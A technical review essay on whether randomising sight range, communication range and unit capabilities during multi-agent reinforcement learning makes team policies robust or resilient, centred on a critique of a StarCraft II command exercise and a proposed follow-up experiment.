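# Randomising Sight Range, Communication Range and Capabilities in Training: Does It Make Multi-Agent Policies Resilient?

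## Scenario parameters, domain randomisation and what counts as resilience

Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) trains several agents by trial and error in a shared environment. The environment returns a numerical reward after the agents act, and a learning algorithm adjusts their policies to increase that reward. A policy is the rule, here a neural network, that maps what an agent has observed to its next action. The agents may be robots, simulated cars or units in a computer game. Training usually takes place in a simulator, and whoever sets it up chooses how far each agent sees, how far its messages carry, how fast it moves and which teammates it has. Scenario parameters are quantities like these, which shape the task and stay fixed for an episode (one run of the task from start to finish).

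A team trained at one setting of the scenario parameters often fails at another. One proposed remedy is domain randomisation, in which the simulator draws new parameters during training, usually for every episode. If this works, it produces a generalist, a single policy that can handle a range of settings, whereas ordinary training produces a specialist for one. Roboticists developed the method for single machines, chiefly for sim-to-real transfer, which means running a policy trained in simulation on physical hardware. Teams add a difficulty, because each member sees a different part of the situation and has to act without knowing what the others have seen.

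### The model of a team

The standard model of such a team is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, defines it by these parts:

- a finite set of $n$ agents
- a set of states $S$, with a probability distribution for the initial state
- a set of actions $A_i$ for each agent $i$; one action from every agent makes up a joint action $\mathbf{a}$
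- a transition function $T(s,\mathbf{a},s')$, the probability that state $s$ turns into $s'$ when the agents take $\mathbf{a}$
- a reward function $R(s,\mathbf{a})$, a single number that the whole team shares
- a set of observations for each agent, and an observation function $O$, the probability of each joint observation once $\mathbf{a}$ has led to $s'$
- a horizon (the number of steps) or a discount factor $\gamma$, which makes later rewards count for less

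The state is a complete description of the situation, which the agents do not observe directly. Agent $i$ has only its history $h_i$, the sequence of its own observations and actions so far, and its local policy $\pi_i$ maps that history to an action or to probabilities over actions. A policy that uses only the latest observation can be arbitrarily worse than one that uses the history. However, using histories greatly increases the number of possible joint policies. Amato counts about $2.6 \times 10^{23{,}517{,}968}$ for four agents with four actions and five possible observations each, over ten steps. Finding the best one is NEXP-complete, which means it takes roughly doubly exponential time in the worst case, while a fully observed problem with a single decision-maker takes polynomial time.

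Researchers therefore train neural networks and measure their performance. The most common scheme is centralised training for decentralised execution. The training algorithm may use the true state and every agent's observations, but the finished policies can use only local histories.

### Where sight, communication and capabilities enter

Write $\xi$ for the list of scenario parameters. Each value of $\xi$ yields its own Dec-POMDP, and different parameters alter different parts of it.

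Changing an agent's sight range changes its observation function. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) introduced the usual test bed, SMAC, a set of StarCraft II battles in which every unit is a separate agent. Each agent observes the distance, relative position, health, shield and type of every living unit within a radius of 9. It observes nothing about other units, so it cannot tell a living teammate outside that radius from a dead one. It can fire only at enemies within 6. Both ranges are the same for every unit, and a later benchmark, *StarCraft+* (2025), keeps the sight range at 9 for all agents.

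Changing the sight range can alter the network's distance inputs as well as which units are visible, because SMAC divides each observed distance by the sight range. An enemy 6 away reads 0.67 at a sight range of 9 and 0.50 at a sight range of 12, so a network trained at 9 would receive misleading distances at 12, even for enemies that were already visible at 9. *Dynamic Sight Range Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) avoids the problem by dividing by 9 whatever the range. An experiment without a fix like this confounds the effect of visibility with the effect of rescaled distances.

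A shorter range does not always withhold useful information. In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) call partial observability meaningful only when one agent sees something that bears on another agent's choice, and the other agent neither knows it nor can infer it. They found little of this in SMAC, where sight exceeds weapon range and the armies start close together. They also trained policies that received only the agent's identity number and the time step. On several maps these policies won as often as policies with the full observation, because the battles began the same way each time and a memorised sequence of moves sufficed. On such maps, varying the sight range would reveal very little about resilience.

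Communication range alters the message channel by limiting each message to the agents near enough to the sender at that step, so who hears whom changes as the team moves. A variant of the model, the Dec-POMDP-Com, adds a set of messages and their costs, though messages can equally be treated as ordinary actions and observations. According to Amato, if messages were instant, free and noiseless, the best plan would be to share every observation at every step, and the team would in effect become a single agent. A shorter range moves the team further from that case, so it has to rely more on what each member can work out alone.

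Capabilities alter the actions and the transition function. An agent's speed changes where a move leads, and its weapon range changes which attacks it can make. Team make-up changes several parts of the model at once, sometimes including $n$. The SMACv2 benchmark draws new unit types and start positions for each episode and replaces the uniform ranges with the true ones for each type, subject to a minimum attack range of 2. Agents do not know their unit type before the battle, so the memorised sequences stop working. The policy without observations learned nothing useful on any map. *Data-Driven Distributed Common Operational Picture from Heterogeneous Platforms using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the StarCraft command exercise behind a proposal to randomise scenario parameters, also gives agents their own sight and shooting ranges.

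### Average, worst case or one setting

Domain randomisation has a simple objective. With $\rho$ for the distribution from which the simulator draws $\xi$, and $\tau$ for the course of one episode, it is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\rho}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p(\tau\mid\pi,\xi)}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t} r_t\Big]\Big].$$

The inner expectation is the policy's average return (its discounted sum of rewards) at one setting. The outer expectation averages those returns over settings, weighting each setting by how often $\rho$ produces it. In practice, the algorithm draws a $\xi$, holds it fixed while the agents play an episode, updates the policy from that episode, and draws again.

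Specialist training is the special case in which $\rho$ puts all its weight on one setting. Worst-case training replaces the outer average with a minimum:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{\xi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p(\tau\mid\pi,\xi)}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t} r_t\Big].$$

This objective counts only the setting where the policy does worst, however rare that setting is. Instead of choosing $\xi$, implementations often train an adversary, another policy that adds disturbances to the agent's actions and earns whatever reward the agent loses. The conditional value at risk, a compromise between the two objectives, averages over only the worst few per cent of draws.

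Maximising average reward does not guarantee good performance in any particular setting. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020) trained simulated walking machines over ranges of friction and body mass. On one machine, Half Cheetah, the randomised policy averaged a reward of 3,864 across its training range, while a policy trained without randomisation averaged 5,659. The randomised policy had learned to do well at low friction and did badly elsewhere. The averaging objective cannot fully explain this result, because the unrandomised policy was itself a candidate solution, so a run that maximised the average would have scored at least about as well. Part of the failure lay in the optimisation, as Vinitsky and colleagues also suggest. When they moved the friction range from 0.1–0.9 to 0.5–1.5, domain randomisation was the most robust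 of the methods they compared. On the other two machines, the randomised policy had already beaten the unrandomised one in the original experiments, by 2,662 to 1,182 and by 6,743 to 6,336.

The choice of $\rho$ therefore matters, and a wide $\rho$ has drawbacks. According to *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026), it makes the learning problem harder and may make the policy more conservative. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) adds that the policy can remain conservative even on the nominal robot, the one that matches the designer's best estimate. So a fair trial of domain randomisation compares the generalist with a specialist both in the conditions the specialist was trained for and outside them.

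### Where the method came from

Domain randomisation was in use before it had that name. Vinitsky and colleagues cite a 1997 paper by Jakobi on noise in evolutionary robotics as an early instance, and *On Globally Optimal Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods for Domain Randomized LQR Synthesis* (2026) names the scenario approach in robust control and robot learning over an ensemble of simulated models as predecessors. Both of these fix their sample of conditions at the outset, whereas domain randomisation typically draws new conditions for each episode. This became practical once simulators could run many variants in parallel.

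The method took hold in robot vision around 2017. Sadeghi and Levine had already flown a real quadrotor with a policy trained on rendered images of varied rooms. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) then stated the hypothesis that, with enough variability in simulation, the real world may look to the model like one more variation. They trained a network to locate objects on a table, using crude simulated images with random, unrealistic textures and varied lighting, camera positions and clutter. On 480 photographs of a real table, the network's average error was 1.5 cm, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm on simulated images.

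Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, extended domain randomisation from appearance to physics. They trained a simulated robot arm to push a puck to a target. The simulator varied 95 parameters, including the mass of each arm segment, joint damping, puck friction and the delay between actions. Some ranges were very wide, with joint damping running from a fifth of its default value to twenty times it. The policy was then used on the real arm without further training. Fixing the delay during training cut the success rate on the real arm from 0.89 to 0.29, so the benefit depended heavily on which quantities varied.

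The method has since spread beyond such arms. *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses it for racing drones, varying thrust, drag and inertia by 10% either way. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) applies it to AI agents that call software tools, with noisy text and failed requests in place of sensor noise and faulty motors.

### Told, inferring and blind policies

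A policy can handle a varying parameter by receiving its value as an input, inferring the value from its history, or using one pattern of behaviour for every value.

In *Preparing for the Unknown*, Yu, Liu and Turk (2017) trained a "universal policy" that takes both the robot's state and the parameters of its physics as input. A simulator can supply those parameters, but a robot in the field usually lacks them, so a separate network estimates them from the last few states and actions and passes the estimate to the policy. Peng and colleagues left out the explicit estimate and gave the policy a recurrent memory (an LSTM, a network that carries information from step to step), from which it could infer the physics. They did give the true parameters to the value function, which estimates future reward and is used only during training.

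Their comparison on the real arm suggests that memory helps. The recurrent policy succeeded in 89% of 28 trials, compared with 67% of 12 for a policy that saw only the current state and 70% of 20 for one that also received the last eight states and actions. A policy trained with neither randomisation nor memory failed in all 10 trials. The samples are small, and the difference between 67% and 70% is not meaningful, but the gain from randomisation is far too large to be luck. *Learning Memory-Based Control for Human-Scale Bipedal Locomotion* (2020) reports more direct evidence of inference in a two-legged robot, Cassie, where the recurrent network's memory encoded important physical parameters. Recurrent networks trained with fixed physics did not transfer reliably to hardware.

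An invented example shows how much the difference can matter. A squad fights some battles with a long sight range and some with a short one. An aggressive specialist policy does very well when the range is long but is ambushed when it is short. A cautious specialist does very well with the short range and badly with the long one, while a compromise policy does passably with both. The first two columns of figures give the chance of winning.

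| Policy | Long range | Short range | Average at equal odds | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive specialist | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.575 | 0.20 |
| Cautious specialist | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.650 | 0.50 |
| Compromise, blind | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.725 | 0.65 |
| Told the range | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.875 | 0.80 |

If the two settings are equally likely, domain randomisation over policies that can't observe the range would choose the compromise policy, and so would worst-case training. The compromise beats both specialists on average, but in each setting it scores 0.15 lower than the specialist suited to that setting. A policy that can observe the range can play aggressively or cautiously as needed, and recovers the full 0.15.

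The ranking depends on the probability $p$ of long range. The aggressive specialist wins $0.20 + 0.75p$ of its battles and the randomised blind policy, a compromise, wins $0.65 + 0.15p$, so the specialist is ahead when $p$ exceeds 0.75. By the same arithmetic, the cautious specialist is ahead when $p$ is below one third. The randomised blind policy is therefore the best of the three only when $p$ is between one third and 0.75. A team that meets long range nine times in ten would do better with the aggressive specialist, unless the rare defeats are unacceptable.

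Inference falls somewhere between. A policy that guesses the range at the start and then plays the matching style wins an average of $0.35 + 0.525q$ of its battles when the ranges are equally likely, where $q$ is the chance that the guess is right. It beats the compromise once $q$ passes about 0.71, and at $q = 0.9$ it wins roughly 0.82 of its battles. In a team, the members also have to agree on the guess, a problem that neither the robot arm nor Cassie had to solve. Each member infers the range from its own history, so if half the squad concludes that it can see far and the other half does not, some attack while others hang back.

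### Tests inside and outside the training range

Any claim that a policy copes with new settings depends on how new those settings were. *Active Domain Randomization* (Mehta, Diaz and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual form of domain randomisation, in which each parameter has a lower and an upper limit and the simulator draws uniformly between them. An in-range test uses fresh values between the limits, and an out-of-range test uses values beyond them. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (Danesh, Wabartha and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter criterion, under which a setting counts as in-distribution only if the training data cover it closely enough, so a value between the limits can still be out-of-distribution if training included too little data near it.

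Many reported gains are in-range. In *GzDRL* (2026), a quadrotor balances a pendulum while its mass, inertia and motor timing vary by up to 10%. Over 1,000 episodes with such variations, the randomised policy averaged 643 and the fixed-parameter policy 440. Even small variations can therefore hurt a policy trained on fixed parameters, but larger ones were not tested. SMACv2 is also in-range for team make-up, because its test battles are new but draw unit types with the same probabilities as in training. Vinitsky and colleagues tested an intermediate case by applying the highest and lowest friction values from the training range to different body parts at once, so that only the combination was new. Half Cheetah's randomised policy again did poorly (3,656 against 5,592), while the other two again gained.

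Policies generalise better beyond their training range when the new settings are easier than when they are harder. Mehta and colleagues varied the engine strength of a simulated moon lander between 8 and 20, where weak engines make landing hard. An agent trained only on strengths from 8 to 11 did better across the whole span than one trained on all of it. They also trained a puck-pushing arm on mostly easy, high-friction settings and tested it on slippery ones outside that range. The agent trained with uniform randomisation lost good behaviour it had learned earlier in training. Success outside the training range is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the new settings were harder than the old ones.

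### Robustness and resilience

Everyday speech treats robustness and resilience as near-synonyms, and so do many MARL papers. Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a study of 82,620 experiments, separate them. Let $u$ be a disturbance drawn from a set $\mathcal{U}$, and let $\rho_0$ be the usual distribution of initial states. Robustness is

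$$J^{\text{robust}}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{u\sim\mathcal{U}}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{s_0\sim\rho_0}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi,u}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t\,\Big|\,s_0\Big]\Big].$$

The team starts normally and the disturbance acts throughout. For resilience, the disturbance has already done its damage by time $t_u$ and left the team in some state $s_u$, with distribution $\rho_u$:

$$J^{\text{resilience}}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{u\sim\mathcal{U}}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{s_u\sim\rho_u}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=t_u}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t\,\Big|\,s_0=s_u\Big]\Big].$$

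The inner expectation no longer contains $u$ because the environment behaves normally from then on. It gives the return the team can still earn from a bad position. Both formulas give absolute returns, so measuring how much performance a team has kept requires comparing the result with the team's undisturbed return.

Li and colleagues illustrate robustness and resilience with a city's power grid. Robustness keeps the supply steady despite sensor noise and fluctuating demand, and in an earthquake it is the share of the supply that survives. Resilience is the grid's return to normal operation afterwards. Similarly, if a radio jammer runs for a robot team's whole mission, the team's score measures robustness. The score measures resilience when the jammer stops after a minute, leaving the robots scattered, and scoring starts from that point.

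Li and colleagues found that some policies recovered well from odd starting positions but failed under persistent noise, which kept distorting their choice of action. Others performed reliably under constant disturbance but could not recover from an unusual state, often because they had seldom been in one during training.

Under these formulas, domain randomisation is training for robustness, because its objective has the same form as $J^{\text{robust}}$ when $u$ is a draw of sight range, communication range or capabilities. That objective does not include $\rho_u$, the distribution of damaged states, so a team trained on it meets such states only when its own mistakes or a hard setting produce them. Randomising the starting state as well comes closer to training for recovery. The drone-racing system does this by starting its training flights up to half a metre out of position horizontally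 and tilted by up to 20 degrees.

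## A StarCraft command exercise and the proposal it led to

The proposal to randomise sight range, communication range and capabilities together comes from a military research project at SRI, a research institute, and the US Army Research Laboratory. In *Data-Driven Distributed Common Operational Picture from Heterogenous Platforms using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Sur, Raghavan and colleagues (2024) trained teams of StarCraft II units to exchange messages, then tested them with shorter sight, without GPS and from new starting positions. They wanted to ease the work of command-post staff, who now piece together reports from the field by hand.

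They say they tested resilience. But by Li and colleagues' definitions, the tests with shorter sight and missing GPS measure robustness, and only the tests with changed starting positions come close to measuring resilience.

### How the agents build a shared picture

A common operational picture (COP) is the military term for an agreed account of where every unit is and what condition it is in. Each agent in the exercise builds its own copy, which covers friendly and enemy units, and updates it at every step:

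1. An encoder network compresses the agent's observation and its previous action into a short vector.
2. The agent sends this vector to its teammates, along with another that summarises its current picture. The summary lets news travel along a chain of agents, even when those at the two ends cannot reach each other directly.
3. An attention network, which learns how much weight to give each incoming message, merges what the agent receives.
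4. A recurrent network adds the result to a running memory, so the agent can keep track of enemies that nobody sees any longer.
5. A decoder turns the memory into a predicted state of the battle, centred on the agent. During training, the algorithm compares this prediction with the true state from the simulator.

The policy receives both the agent's own observation and the running memory. If a message is jammed or comes from out of range, the receiver gets a vector of zeros, and the sender gets no notice of the failure. When the initial positions are known, for instance from reconnaissance, the agents can load them into the memory at the start.

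The pictures showed unit positions fairly accurately, with a normalised squared error below 0.05, but the error for health was about 0.1. In an example from the largest scenario, enemy positions beyond visual range were inaccurate.

### QMIX and the baselines

The policies themselves come from QMIX, a standard algorithm for centralised training and decentralised execution. Each agent $i$ has a network that assigns a value $Q_i(h_i,a_i)$ to every action it could take, given its history. A mixing network combines these into a value for the whole team. Gupta, Hare and colleagues (2026), in *SACHI*, state the rule it has to obey:

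$$Q_{\text{tot}} = f_{\text{mix}}(Q_1,\dots,Q_n;\,s), \qquad \frac{\partial Q_{\text{tot}}}{\partial Q_i}\ge 0 \ \text{ for every } i.$$

Raising one agent's value can therefore never lower the team's. If every agent picks the action it values most, the team automatically picks the joint action with the highest $Q_{\text{tot}}$. This is why the agents can act separately after training, when the mixing network and the true state $s$ are no longer available. In outline, training shrinks the squared gap

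$$\Big(r_t+\gamma\max_{\mathbf{a}'}Q_{\text{tot}}(s_{t+1},\mathbf{a}')-Q_{\text{tot}}(s_t,\mathbf{a}_t)\Big)^2,$$

so that the value of a joint action comes to match the reward it earns plus the value of what follows. The rule has a cost: QMIX cannot represent a task in which an agent's ranking of its own actions should depend on what a teammate does at the same moment.

Sur and colleagues added the errors in the shared picture to QMIX's training objective and trained everything together for 20 million steps. They compared the result with plain QMIX, which has no messages, and with two stronger versions. One gives every agent the initial state of the battle as an extra input. The other, QMIX with cross-attention, gives every agent the raw observations of all its teammates. For some tests they also ran TarMAC, NDQ and MASIA, three published methods in which agents learn what to tell each other.

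### The three battles

In Air-Ground Recon, one flying scout and ten ground units hunt one enemy, which dies only if all ten ground units attack it before time runs out. The scout and the enemy start in the same corner of the map. The ground units start scattered, so they have to find out which corner to go to.

In the Withdrawing Attack, or 3S-vs-5Z, three ranged units fight five melee units. The ranged units can win by repeatedly retreating out of reach and shooting, while spreading the damage among themselves.

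TigerClaw is closer to army planning. Army experts devised it at a course for captains at Fort Moore, Georgia. It sets an armoured task force against a larger variety of enemy units in a desert, where a dry river valley can be crossed at only four points. The team wins by destroying 80% of the enemy. Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues (2021) describe in *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence* how the Army Research Laboratory rebuilt the scenario in StarCraft II, with siege tanks standing in for armour and marines for infantry. They took unit speeds from the operation's orders and weapon ranges from open sources, but had to estimate damage and health, which is a reason to vary those values in training. In that earlier work a single learned commander controlled the whole force, whereas Sur and colleagues made each unit an agent.

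### Shorter sight than in training

For the sight-range test, Sur and colleagues trained every policy at one range and then cut the range by a third and by two thirds. The figures are win rates.

| Scenario and sight ranges | Method | Training range | One third shorter | Two thirds shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TigerClaw (30, 20, 10 pixels) | QMIX | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| | QMIX with initial state | 0.91 | – | 0.53 |
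| | QMIX with cross-attention | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| | Shared picture | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.64 |
| 3S-vs-5Z (9, 6, 3 pixels) | QMIX | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.00 |
| | QMIX with initial state | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.00 |
| | QMIX with cross-attention | 0.99 | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| | Shared picture | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.00 |
| Air-Ground Recon (9, 6, 3 pixels) | QMIX | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| | QMIX with initial state | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
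| | QMIX with cross-attention | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| | Shared picture | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.92 |

In TigerClaw, plain QMIX lost half its win rate at 10 pixels, while the shared-picture method kept about 70%, so communication clearly helped. But cross-attention, which passes on raw observations without building a picture, did just as well at 10 pixels, so building the picture improved results only at 20 pixels.

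The picture made a much larger difference in 3S-vs-5Z at 6 pixels. Cross-attention fell to 0.11, far below plain QMIX, which has no messages, so access to teammates' observations had made the policy more fragile. At 3 pixels every method lost every battle, probably because the three shooters no longer saw the enemy early enough to retreat. Nobody trained a policy at that range, so we don't know whether any could win there.

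Air-Ground Recon is a poor test of sight range, since agents that know the initial state win 98% of battles with a sight range of 3 pixels. *Enhancing Multi-Agent Coordination through Common Operating Picture Integration* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2023), a workshop paper that preceded the exercise, points out that the enemy in Air-Ground Recon mostly stays in place. Agents that know where it started hardly need to see it.

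In that workshop paper, Yu and colleagues also trained plain QMIX separately at six sight ranges in Air-Ground Recon, which is the closest thing to a set of sight-range specialists. The win rate was 39% at a range of 5, 63% at 10 and 99% at 30, so the task is hard with short sight even for a team trained for it. They concluded that longer sight also improved performance from unfamiliar starting positions. That holds roughly for two of their three changed starts, but in the third the win rate was 51% at a range of 10, 9% at 20 and 48% at 30. They did not test any of these policies at another policy's range or train a generalist.

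Two omissions limit what the sight-range test can establish. First, SMAC divides distances by the sight range, so changing the range also rescales the inputs. Sur and colleagues list distances in pixels among the inputs but do not say whether they kept this division, so rescaling may explain part of the losses. Second, they do not report how many times they trained each method. Each figure comes from 5,000 test battles, so chance in the battles adds a standard error of less than 0.01, but chance in training can have a much larger effect. For example, plain QMIX won 63% of Air-Ground Recon battles in the 2023 paper and 47% in the 2024 paper, under nominally the same training conditions.

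### What retraining without GPS recovered

A team that does badly with short sight may lack information, or it may have learned habits that suit long sight. Randomised training can help with the habits but cannot supply the missing information. The sight-range test does not separate these two causes, but the GPS test does, because Sur and colleagues also trained their method without GPS from the start.

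Each agent normally receives its own map coordinates, and GPS jamming replaces them with zeros. Partial jamming leaves GPS working only for the scout in Air-Ground Recon, one random unit in 3S-vs-5Z, and the helicopter and scout platoons in TigerClaw.

| Training and test | Air-Ground Recon | 3S-vs-5Z | TigerClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with GPS, tested with it | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Trained with GPS, tested with partial GPS | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
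| Trained with GPS, tested with none | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Trained and tested with none | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.88 |

In Air-Ground Recon, losing GPS lowered performance by 0.29, and a team trained without GPS recovered 0.26 of that, so nearly all of the loss came from having trained for the wrong conditions. The same was true in TigerClaw, where the team trained without GPS did as well as the one that had it. GPS was evidently unnecessary there, but a team that always had it learned to depend on it. In 3S-vs-5Z, however, retraining recovered nothing. Sur and colleagues count this as a success, since their original policy matched the retrained one. It also means that switching GPS on and off during training would probably have helped little in that scenario.

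The retrained policy is a specialist, not the upper bound they describe. A generalist could in principle beat it, for example by learning something with GPS that remains useful without GPS. Still, the comparison is the most informative one in the exercise as a rough guide to how much randomisation could recover.

The abstract mentions resilience to disrupted communications, but no reported experiment varies the communication range or jams messages. The 2023 paper did switch off all messages during testing. Yu and colleagues found that this lowered the win rate by about 20% for one of the changed starts in 3S-vs-5Z, but made less difference in scenarios where the enemy was mostly stationary.

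### New starting positions

For the last test, Sur and colleagues gave the units starting positions they had not had in training. In TigerClaw, the shared-picture method kept its win rate of 0.91 from one new start and scored 0.86 from the other, compared with 0.84 and 0.73 for plain QMIX. In Air-Ground Recon, it also beat plain QMIX by a wide margin, but QMIX with the initial state did better still on two of the three starts.

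In 3S-vs-5Z, the method and plain QMIX both won every battle from the usual start, but the method had a lower win rate than plain QMIX on all three changed starts (0.78 against 0.87, 0.54 against 0.75, and 0.77 against 0.91). The method's additional inputs may be the cause, since a new start makes the messages and the picture unfamiliar as well as the observations. QMIX with the initial state did even worse on the first changed start, with a win rate of 0.11.

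The paper reports an average win rate of 0.837 for the shared-picture method and 0.645 for TarMAC, which it ranks second. That ranking leaves out the QMIX baselines, and the averages include the starts used in training. Over the eight changed starts alone, the shared-picture method averages 0.79, cross-attention 0.75, plain QMIX 0.66 and TarMAC 0.59, so the shared-picture method still leads, but by much less. The 2023 paper similarly claims the best result on eight of nine changed starts, but its detailed figures show five.

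### The proposal

None of these policies trained with randomised ranges. Starting positions varied within set regions of the map, but sight range stayed the same throughout training. In their discussion of future work, Sur and colleagues propose randomly varying the scenario, sight range, communication range, starting positions, capabilities "etc." during training. They call this multi-task training and expect it to make the pictures and the policies more resilient.

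The idea was already in circulation at the Army Research Laboratory. In 2021, Goecks and colleagues listed the ability to randomise conditions among the features a military simulator needs for training, and said it was an open question how much variety to include.

Sur and colleagues consider the extension straightforward, and for most of the list it is. Changing the sight range only changes which entries of the observation are zero, and changing the communication range does the same to messages. Varying the scenario is harder. *Open-ended Multi-agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-modal LLMs* (2026) explains that in standard SMAC the size and meaning of the observations and actions depend on the number and types of units, so a policy trained on one map cannot run on another. Padding every input to the largest size solves this but adds irrelevant entries, which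 can slow learning. The networks in the exercise already assume a fixed maximum number of agents, and Sur and colleagues call variable team size an unsolved problem.

Searches of the later literature found no paper, by this group or any other, that carries out the proposed test, though some work comes close. *TACTIC* (Yu, Mishra and colleagues, 2025), which shares two authors with the 2023 paper, draws random sight ranges while training the message system but then trains each policy at a single range. *Dynamic Sight Range Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* varies the range between episodes, including in 3S-vs-5Z, to find the best one for the team, but does not test whether the finished policy works at other ranges. SMACv2 randomises unit types, which covers part of the capabilities item.

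### The missing experiment

TigerClaw would be the best of the three scenarios for a first test, because win rates there fell with sight range without hitting zero. The comparison needs these policies:

| Policy | Sight range in training (pixels) | Training steps |
|---|---|---|
| Five specialists | 5, 10, 20, 30 or 40 | 20 million each |
| Generalist, single budget | Random between 10 and 30, omitting 18 to 22 | 20 million |
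| Generalist, pooled budget | The same | 100 million |

Every policy would then play at all five ranges. The generalist has trained on both sides of 20 but not near it, so 20 tests whether it can handle an unfamiliar range within the span it trained on. The ranges of 5 and 40 lie outside that span. Play at 5 is probably harder than in training, and play at 40 is probably easier. For each test range, a specialist trained only at that range shows what a team can achieve there.

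"Equal compute" can mean two things here, so there are two generalists. One gets as much training as a single specialist, spread over many ranges, which is the fair comparison for someone deciding how to train a single policy. The other gets as much training as all five specialists combined, a comparison that suits someone who would otherwise train and maintain all five.

Let $W(a\to b)$ be the win rate of a policy trained at range $a$ and tested at range $b$, with $\rho$ standing for randomised training. Then

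$$\underbrace{W(b\to b)-W(a\to b)}_{\text{loss from training at } a}=\underbrace{W(\rho\to b)-W(a\to b)}_{\text{gain from randomising}}+\underbrace{W(b\to b)-W(\rho\to b)}_{\text{shortfall against the specialist}}.$$

For GPS, the left-hand side was 0.26, 0.00 and 0.15 in the three scenarios. For sight range in TigerClaw, it is unknown. The shared-picture team scored 0.64 at 10 pixels after training at 30. If a specialist at 10 pixels also scored about 0.64, randomisation would have almost nothing to recover, whereas if the specialist scored 0.85, there would be 0.21 to recover.

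A comparison of this kind already exists for a single navigating robot. In *Beyond Specialization* (2026), a policy trained on several types of map reached its goal in 76.7% of mazes, compared with 75.1% for a policy trained only on mazes and 3.3% for one trained only on sparse maps. On sparse maps, the combined policy did almost as well as the sparse-map specialist, at 99.1% compared with 99.5%. A team could do worse, because its members also have to adapt in compatible ways.

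The width of the training range should vary too. *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026) compares training without randomisation to training with four increasingly wide ranges, on simulated single-agent control tasks. Narrow randomisation often helped near the standard setting, and widening it further could undo some of the gain. Training on the wider ranges did not consistently give the best results, even at shifted settings that only those ranges covered.

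Running the whole design with both plain QMIX and the shared-picture method would separate the benefit of randomisation from that of communication. The inputs should express distance on the same scale at every range. Comparing the generalist with a version that receives the sight range as an input would show how much performance it loses without that information. The same design could then test communication range, followed by both ranges together, with some combinations held out of training.

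The experiment needs a moderate amount of computation. Without the informed generalist or the extra widths, the table requires 11 training runs of 20 million steps each. Repeating these runs five times for each of the two methods, to average out luck in training, brings the total to 2.2 billion steps. Goecks and colleagues simulated 8 million steps a day with 35 parallel processes on their TigerClaw map. At that speed, the experiment would take about nine months on one such set-up, or four weeks on ten.

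## Sight range: why seeing further can hurt, and how policies transfer

When Sur and colleagues cut the sight range in TigerClaw by two thirds, QMIX's win rate fell by half. But seeing further can also lower performance. *Complementary Attention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Shao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes how agents with short sight can hardly sense their teammates and cooperate badly, while agents with long sight are prone to "distracted attention", in which trivial details of their surroundings affect what they do. Later papers call this the sight range dilemma.

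The dilemma complicates the proposal to randomise sight range. If performance peaks at some middle range, drawing ranges uniformly means that some training episodes use ranges too short for the task and others use ranges so long that they slow learning.

### More information, slower learning

Longer sight could not hurt a perfect learner. An agent that sees as far as $d'$ can ignore everything beyond a shorter distance $d$ and act as if its range were $d$. If $J(\pi,d)$ is the average return of policy $\pi$ at sight range $d$, then

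$$\max_{\pi} J(\pi,d')\;\ge\;\max_{\pi} J(\pi,d)\quad\text{whenever } d'>d.$$

When a team does worse with longer sight, the problem is the training. The network has to learn which inputs to ignore, and training may end before it has learned this.

The learning curves that Liao, Wu and Wu report in *Dynamic Sight Range Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* fit this account. They trained QMIX at several fixed ranges in Level-Based Foraging, a game in which players on a 10-by-10 grid team up to collect food. After 2 million steps, teams that saw two cells in each direction were ahead, followed by teams that saw four and then six. By the end of training, the two-cell teams had levelled off and the other two groups had overtaken them.

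Other tasks show similar effects. In *SCRIMP* (2023), a method for steering many robots through a crowded grid, a field of view of 5 gave the best results, with a 72% success rate for 128 robots. Larger fields of view needed larger networks, which took longer to train. *Goal-Oriented Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Decentralized Agent Teams* (2025) reports that agents finished tasks in fewer steps when they had a limited observation range, probably because they took in less irrelevant information from agents with other goals.

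The StarCraft evidence is less clear. Liao and colleagues trained QMIX on six SMAC maps, and its average win rate fell from 0.54 at a sight range of 9 to 0.39 at 15 and 0.27 at 21. However, QMIX's mixing network normally receives the simulator's true state, and they instead gave it all the agents' observations joined end to end, because the true state is often unavailable in real systems. Longer sight makes those observations overlap more, which adds redundant information to the input. When they restored the true state on one map, with eight marines against nine, the decline became much less noticeable.

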